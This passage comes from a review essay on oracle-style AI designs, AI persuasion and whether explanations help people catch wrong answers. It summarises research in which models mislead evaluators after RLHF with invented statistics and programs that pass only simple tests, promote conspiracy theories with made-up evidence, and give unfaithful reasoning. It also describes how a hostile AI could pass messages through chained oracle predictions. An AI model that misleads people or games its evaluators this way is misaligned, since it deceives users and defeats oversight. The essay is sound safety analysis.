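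In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced, so an oracle that had to give one number would be choosing her chance of success. Heitzig proposes that it report a range fixed by a rule instead. Suppose the chance of success is 40% if the oracle stays silent. Announcing 40% lowers it to about 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to about 23%, and repeating this brings it down to 10%. The rule then gives a range from 10% to 40%, provided that announcing a range never pushes the outcome beyond what the single values in it would produce. This leaves the oracle no choice to make, but the founder gets a less precise answer. A version that included all three self-fulfilling values would run from 10% to 90% and give her very little information.

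A second objection is that training might not produce the oracle its designers intended. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect users to repeat a question after an erasure, perhaps in different words, because they still want the answer. The oracle would then learn from an outcome that its second answer had influenced. In a discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong favored rarer erasures over repeated questions. Rarer erasures would inconvenience users less often but slow down learning. With one erasure per thousand questions, an oracle would need a million questions to get a thousand training examples.

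The design can also fail when people use several oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's, so the two forecasts may converge on a price that comes true only because someone announced it. The contest exposed a similar flaw, which the entrant cousin_it called a "bucket brigade". If the periods that oracles predict overlap, a hostile AI system built years from now could influence an answer that a later oracle predicts, and a chain of such predictions could carry its message back to the present. Cousin_it accepted that users could break the chain by not consulting any oracle after an erasure until the period covered by the hidden prediction had passed.

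Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs also need an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current question. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong replied to doubts about this that the designers choose the reward and can make it end with each question. Rubi and Johannes think such training might well produce such an oracle, but say that existing methods could neither guarantee this nor test for it. An oracle with longer-term aims could behave the same way during training.

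*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor without erasures. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers never count for or against it in training. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They give theoretical reasons to expect both numbers to be small. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate predictions.

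Finally, both of the older designs rule out many useful questions. Asking a counterfactual oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone will test the treatment after an erasure. A low-bandwidth oracle can't suggest a treatment that isn't on its list, and neither oracle can hold a long discussion to clarify what the listener means.

*Contest* offers a partial answer. Suppose a funder wants to know which of a million AI safety projects to support. A low-bandwidth oracle names one, and the funder supports both that project and a random one. After a year, the oracle gets its reward if the funder judges that its choice did better. This lets the oracle help with a question whose answer can't be looked up. But choosing one name from a million conveys about 20 bits, four times as many as in the 5-bit example, so this method would be safe only if a message of that length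 were safe.

### A correct forecast can still do harm

Short answers limit the harm an oracle can do through wording, which the next section describes. But a short answer can still be false, and acting on a true one can still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict each patient's chance of surviving six months, and treats only those with the best chances.

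The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the treatment was helping. They now die even sooner, while patients with slow-growing tumours still receive treatment that does them no good. The survival gap between the two groups grows, and the model still separates them well. A hospital that checked only how well the predictions distinguished patients who survived from those who died would see no reason to stop using the model.

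## What can a persuasive argument do to a listener?

An oracle that gives arguments can choose words for their effect on the listener, unlike one that picks from a fixed list. It might do this because it is anti-aligned, or only because its training rewarded answers that people believed.

Such an oracle can mislead by omission without lying, as the argument for a draw did in the first section's chess ending. Psychologists call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models slant factual material, draws on older research showing that emphasis, the order of arguments and even the precision of a number can change how people interpret the same facts.

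An oracle can also rely on claims the listener cannot test and on polish, which Goldman warned a novice may mistake for knowledge.

### A prosecutor who never lies

A speaker can steer even a perfectly rational listener just by choosing which evidence to gather, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a judge and a prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full results.

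Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect test, she would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

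A short message doesn't protect the listener. The test result is only a single bit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing a rational listener can achieve as much by recommending an action as by sending any longer message, so restricting an oracle to verdicts would not prevent this kind of steering.

But the judge is not misled on average. She puts the chance of guilt at 50% for the 60 defendants with a flag and at zero for the other 40, which averages out to the 30% she started with. She also makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. She can reduce the prosecutor's influence by demanding more certainty, because the highest conviction rate he can get is the prior chance of guilt divided by the certainty she requires. That rate is 60% (0.3/0.5) if she requires 50% certainty and 33% (0.3/0.9) if she requires 90%.

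This protection depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor produced the evidence. Suppose instead that the prosecutor runs three independent tests and reports only one that came out against the defendant. Each test flags every guilty person and one innocent person in five, so an innocent defendant has a 49% chance of failing at least one. A judge who thinks there was only one test will put the chance of guilt at 68% and convict, when the real chance is 47%.

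| What the judge has, per 100 defendants | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best test, which she understands | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| One result out of three, which she thinks was the only one | 30 | 34 | 66 |

In the last row, the judge hears only true statements and still does worse than if she had ignored them. Someone who consults an argument-giving oracle is usually more like her than like the judge who understands the test, because they don't know how many facts the oracle left out and no law requires it to report them.

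### Wrong answers with and without reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how adding reasons to a wrong answer changes its effect on people's beliefs. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 for definitely false to 5 for definitely true. An AI system then labelled each headline "true" or "false", and people could revise their ratings. About half of the participants saw only the label, and the others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the time, the system deceptively gave the wrong label. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

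Labeling a false headline as true raised belief in it by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised belief by a further 0.32. Explanations strengthened the effect of labeling a true headline as false by an estimated 0.72 points. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it.

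Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive ones were more novel. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, and the difference may arise simply because a reader who already rates a headline about right has little room to change the rating when an honest explanation confirms it.

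People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation didn't support its conclusion. For true headlines, the logic of the explanation made no significant difference.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also used trivia. Its table of examples labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive. These labels are the wrong way round, because flight recorders are orange. The results above come only from headlines.

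The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer to comparing the two kinds of oracle. For each of 420 students, they picked the reasoning question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. An AI adviser then gave a wrong answer to that question. Some students discussed the question with the adviser for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line statement presenting the wrong answer as correct. Of the students who had the discussion, 42% abandoned the right answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the statement.

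| The adviser's four earlier answers | Did students learn which were right? | Persuaded by a bare wrong answer | Persuaded by a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 25% | 67% |
| All wrong | Yes | 6% | 21% |
| All right | No | 19% | 38% |
| All wrong | No | 16% | 48% |

Conversation at least doubled the success of a wrong answer in every row. But the adviser was always wrong on the last question, so these figures don't measure how many right answers listeners would have accepted only after conversation.

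Other results from Jones and colleagues suggest that it would have rescued some. In the first conversation of their two earlier experiments, on questions that students felt very sure about, the model changed students' minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, being open to persuasion helps if the adviser is right in more than about 40% of disagreements. If true and false arguments were equally persuasive, the adviser would have to be right more than half the time. The advantage for the truth disappeared on questions that students were unsure about, and bare answers never showed one. Arguments therefore carried some information about the truth, but mostly for listeners who already felt sure of an answer, who are the people least likely to ask an oracle.

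### Training that rewards being believed

An AI system can mislead people without being instructed to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. If the raters can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, training rewards both equally.

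Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two language models that were small for the time. One answered questions about long passages. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote short programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to run and test.

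RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the models more correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward, and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. With the first reading reward, evaluators choosing between two answers chose the wrong one 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

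The reading model learned to support wrong answers with selected quotations, more consistent reasoning and invented evidence. Once it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Training rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators also tended to write simple tests. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests and failed harder ones.

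When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models were right more often, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the danger came from what the training rewarded, and that learning to argue doesn't have to make a model deceptive.

Paltering can also do more harm after this kind of training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) scored how well evaluators' decisions turned out after they consulted an AI assistant. Before RLHF, paltering lowered the score by an estimated 0.49. After RLHF, it lowered the score by an estimated 0.89, more than any other misleading tactic compared, including unsupported claims.

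### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a conversation change people's minds in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK and compared the participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than the plain instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Conversation was also more persuasive than a static 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for one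 model and 52% for another. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

The most persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, conversations averaged 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained about six, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener in those conditions therefore heard about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

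Hackenburg and colleagues also found that selecting for persuasion could lower accuracy. A model scored at least 12 possible replies and picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

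Later experiments tested how much the volume of text matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, level with debaters who had practised against it. Limiting the length of an oracle's arguments would probably weaken them too, but the AI in this experiment kept most of its effect with messages of about 50 words.

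### The same conversation can correct or mislead

Persuasive arguments can also correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking to a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes using the same approach in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who discussed their theory with the model believed it less afterward than people who had an unrelated chat or read a fact sheet.

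Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Fact checks rated 91% of the theories false. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference between the sizes of the two effects was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

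Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. Of the people who heard it refute a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards its side, compared with 7% of those who heard it defend one.

The ordinary version of GPT-4o was almost as good at promoting the theories, raising belief by 11.9 points. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. After a second conversation rebutting the false claims, this fell to 10%.

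Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its power to promote the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its power to refute them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for a theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Banning false statements therefore helps, but it doesn't stop an oracle from misleading people with true ones.

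More capable models varied widely in their effect on belief. When the researchers explicitly allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Evidence that nobody checks

These experiments suggest that AI systems persuade largely by offering what looks like evidence. Much of it can be checked in principle, and the researchers did check hundreds of thousands of claims, but the participants were in the middle of a conversation and mostly had to judge the claims without checking them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the relevant passage and still accepted invented quotations and statistics, because they had only three minutes to search several thousand words.

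In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) recommends measuring how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how far people's beliefs change, because counting the tactics doesn't show whether they worked.

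Two of the results seem to conflict. Permission to invent facts made a model no more persuasive about politics, yet an instruction to be accurate made its arguments for conspiracy theories much less persuasive. This is likely because each side of a policy dispute has plenty of true facts to draw on, while a false theory has fewer. If so, requiring accuracy would protect listeners most on questions where the true facts point mainly one way. It would protect them less on a question such as whether to build a power station, where an anti-aligned oracle could make many true statements in favour of the wrong decision.

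After the false claims were rebutted, participants in the first study believed their theory less than they had at the start, so the effect of a misleading argument need not last. This is only partly reassuring, because they had no more chance to check the rebuttal than the original argument. They also heard it from the same kind of model, after learning that the first conversation had misled them. Someone who consults a single anti-aligned oracle gets neither the warning nor the rebuttal.

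## Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

AI systems also make honest mistakes, and researchers have often tested whether explanations help people to catch them.

The most informative experiments compare people who work without AI, people who see only the AI's answer, and people who see the answer with an explanation. Researchers need the first group to tell whether the AI helped at all, and the second to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

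Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used all three groups. They gave 300 people short descriptions of real individuals. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether someone had a high income. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to produce the AI's prediction.

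On the income questions, where the AI was right 84% of the time, both groups with AI help did better than the group without it, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. On reoffending, where the AI was right 69% of the time, neither kind of help significantly improved accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations didn't significantly improve their ability to tell the difference. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the answer-only group, they could easily have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

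In many earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Any explanation that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them tell when the AI was right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used AI systems about as accurate as people. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The group that received answers without explanations also saw how confident the AI was.

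On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy on this task or the others. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, they improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

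A more recent experiment with LSAT questions had a different result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only a model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. The model alone was right 60% of the time. With these explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the best rates of any kind of help tested. Explanations can therefore help people reject wrong answers, although people in this experiment still failed to correct more than half of them.

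The source of the explanations may account for some of the difference. Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for every wrong LSAT choice themselves, because they found no program that could do it well. A language model may write weaker arguments for wrong answers than they did.

### Explanations from language models

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High school graduates received difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and no group worked without AI.

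| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning, or an argument for the answer, makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures are less discouraging. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised them by 14 and 4 points. By the formula in the first section, with half of the answers wrong, showing the one-sided argument helps on balance unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as accepting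 a right one does good. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for both sides, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven points could be chance.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examines how people respond to explanations that are convincing but wrong. In the study, 80 people judged claims that others had written to be hard to check. Some participants saw an answer and explanation from ChatGPT, which was right 78% of the time. Others saw Wikipedia passages or ChatGPT's arguments for both sides.

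| What people saw | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Nobody saw ChatGPT's answer without an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the harm the answer alone would have caused. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages.

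The best kind of help depends on how often ChatGPT is right. At the rates in the table, the explanation gives higher average accuracy than the passages if ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. Arguments for both sides are better than a single explanation only if ChatGPT is right less than 60% of the time.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about where a judge had died and been buried, then gave facts that supported the claim. Invented facts were harder to catch. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, and ChatGPT's argument for it repeated this. Torre ranked fifth, but nothing in the argument revealed the error, so a reader would have had to look up the ranking.

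In *Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked facts using a model that showed its reasoning with its answers. They were more willing to take its advice when the reasoning was correct, which suggests that they noticed some of its flaws. But they were also more willing when the model expressed certainty, which a model can do even when it is wrong. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request.

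A model that answers well doesn't necessarily explain well. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people answered general-knowledge questions before and after reading explanations from three early language models. On one set of questions, only 18% of the explanations changed the majority answer from wrong to right. The model with the most accurate answers also produced the largest share of explanations that left readers with the wrong answer.

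### When an explanation makes an answer easier to check

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They reviewed 29 comparisons. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so hindsight may account for some of this pattern.

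Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way out, a person can't check the answer without solving the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. But a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove there is no way out. A path to one exit also doesn't prove that exit is the nearest, because the person would need to see the paths to the others. The argument for a draw in the first section's chess ending had the same weakness, since it left out one of White's options.

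When people can check answers easily, even a very unreliable oracle can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. The AI they consult is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise every right answer. They accept those answers and otherwise work alone, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%. If they followed the AI without checking, both would do far worse than they do alone.

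A quotation can also settle a question. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that he was born in Ulm is enough. Quotations work badly when the question is whether a film review is positive, because an AI can quote several sentences of real praise and leave out the conclusion, in which the reviewer calls the film terrible. A quotation is also useful only if the reader confirms that it is real, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators sometimes failed to do.

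Forecasts are harder to check. An explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend may be sensible, but it can't show what the defendant will do. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applicants who get the same forecast from an AI, but only one repays the loan. Judged by outcomes, trusting the AI counts as over-reliance in one case and good judgment in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person alone. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. The standard is sensible when errors are accidental, but a good record is little protection against an anti-aligned oracle.

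An explanation usually makes a diagnosis easier to check than a forecast, but harder to check than a route through a maze. If an oracle reports lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good grounds to distrust its reasoning. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to start again. If the highlighted area is inside the lung, the explanation looks sensible but doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right. The oracle would give the doctor something better to check if it named a test that could confirm the diagnosis.

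The medical results these reviews cite are consistent with this. Bansal and colleagues list a study in which people predicted dangerously low blood oxygen. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with an AI that explained its predictions, but the AI alone scored 0.81. Fok and Weld also list a study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which people and an AI that gave explanations did no better together than either did alone.

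### Getting people to check

People may not check an explanation even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some groups it also showed a path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

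The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones, which took less work to solve. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information but were tedious to follow, and they worked no better than showing the answer alone. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

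In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This shows how much a clear warning helps, but a system can only mark errors it has detected. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas an argument that misleads by omission has no such mistake to find.

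If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people will probably check less as AI systems improve, because each check will be less likely to find a mistake. That would help an anti-aligned oracle that lies only rarely.

One possible remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice, as the player does in Miller and colleagues' chess proposal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for advice.

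On the questions that the AI got wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people shown the AI's advice immediately did so 8% of the time. The three designs meant to make people think raised this to 27%, with no significant difference between them, so deciding first was not clearly better than waiting. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with these designs as with immediate advice (57% against 56%), which suggests that people also made less use of good advice. Over-reliance tended to be lower with the designs that people liked and trusted less. Every group with AI help saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with the AI's answer alone.

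Another approach is to give people easy access to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's fact-checks or do more research. They could open the documents behind each verdict with one click, and overwhelmingly called them the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation looked inadequate. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

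An oracle could also point to evidence without arguing from it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and were about as accurate. The explanations also led to quick decisions, but people relied on them too much and made more mistakes, which long answers could make worse.

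### Faithful and checkable explanations

An explanation can be checkable without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. Suppose an oracle says that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. It might have found the factors by trying numbers one by one, by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or by remembering them from its training data. If it remembered them but claimed to have worked them out, its account would be unfaithful. As with the winning moves in the first section's chess ending, this doesn't affect the proof, because anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

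A faithful explanation can be impossible to check. A system that adds up thousands of weighted factors could explain its calculation exactly by listing every weight, but a person couldn't go through them all, and even a correct calculation wouldn't prove that the prediction was true. Fok and Weld therefore argue that for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. Faithful explanations are more useful for finding faults in a system or predicting how it will behave on other questions. They could also help reveal whether an oracle is anti-aligned, but such an oracle would have a strong reason not to give one.

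Language models' stated reasoning does not reliably show how they reached their answers. Palod and colleagues cite experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) in which models sometimes left out what had influenced them. They also cite evidence that correct reasoning and correct answers are only loosely related. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary instead of the full reasoning, so what people read may be even less accurate about how the model reached its answer.

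People may also be poor at recognising a faithful explanation. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 57% of the full reasoning texts, which DeepSeek R1 had produced while working out its answers, and for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. Someone who can't check an answer, such as the patient deciding on an operation, has the most need of a faithful explanation but may well prefer one written only to sound convincing.

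## What do chess engines and the tools that explain them show?

Chess engines play far better than any human, and anyone can consult one for free. Chess suits research on explanations because researchers can use a program to check whether a recommended move is good and, often, whether the reasons given for it are true.

### A move, a number and a line

An engine such as Stockfish, which examines millions of positions a second, outputs a move, an evaluation and a principal variation. The evaluation is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, convert an evaluation of *c* centipawns into a percentage chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

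*100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))*.

An advantage of 100 centipawns, or one pawn, gives a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of 1,000 gives about 98%. A move that loses a pawn's worth of advantage therefore lowers the chance of winning by nine percentage points in a level position, but by only about one in an easily winning position.

The evaluation makes the verdict more precise but gives no reason for it. The engine's only argument is the principal variation, and a well-known beginner's trap shows how much such a line can leave out. White brings the queen out early with 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4, threatening to take the pawn on f7. An adviser could recommend this plan and support it with the line 3...Nf6 4.Qxf7 checkmate. A beginner can confirm that every move in the line is legal and that the last one ends the game. But Black has 28 legal moves after 3.Bc4, and the line shows only one of them.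 Black can instead play 3...g6, which blocks the queen's path to f7 and attacks the queen.

An engine wouldn't support the plan with that line, because it looks for Black's best reply at every turn. The listener still sees only the reply that the engine selected, and has to trust that the other 27 are no better for Black. A full proof would need an answer to every Black reply. If Black had 28 choices at each of three turns, the proof would cover 28³ lines, or almost 22,000. Most principal variations stop before the game is over, so the listener also has to trust the engine's evaluation of the position where the line stops.

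The best move can also be bad advice, because an engine's evaluation assumes good play afterward. Suppose one move has an expected score of 90% with perfect play but only 40% if a beginner continues, while a simpler move has 70% with perfect play and 55% with the beginner. An engine would recommend the first move, but the beginner would do better with the second.

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how people of different strengths will play and score. They then had an AI system replace some of a player's moves with those the model predicted would work best for that player. In an experiment with 20 people and 600 games, these moves significantly improved the results of weaker and average players. For strong players, they worked as well as Stockfish's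 choices. Explanations might have taught the weaker players how to follow up Stockfish's moves, but the experiment didn't test any.

### Perfect verdicts that experts can't explain

Players can look up any position with up to seven pieces in an endgame tablebase, a database that gives the result if both sides play perfectly, and often the number of moves needed to win. A program builds it backwards from every possible checkmate. It finds the positions in which one side can give checkmate at once, then those in which the other side can't avoid reaching one of these, and so on. Any positions left at the end are draws.

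Some of these verdicts have overturned expert opinion. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a king and knight could avoid losing to a king and two bishops by taking up a particular defensive formation. A tablebase that the computer scientist Ken Thompson created in 1983 showed that the bishops generally win, though checkmate can take as many as 78 moves. The longest known win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought some wins of more than 200 moves were as baffling to a grandmaster as to a beginner.

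A program can check a tablebase by testing every position. If a position is listed as mate in 262, White must have a move after which every Black reply leads to a position listed as mate in 261 or fewer. A player can also look up an answer to any defence and win the game. Neither check gives the player an idea to use in another game. A complete proof can therefore show whether an answer is right without helping anyone understand it.

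A perfect verdict can also answer a slightly different question from the one a player has in mind. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebases ignore this rule, so a position they list as a win may be a draw in a real game.

### What players learn from an explained move

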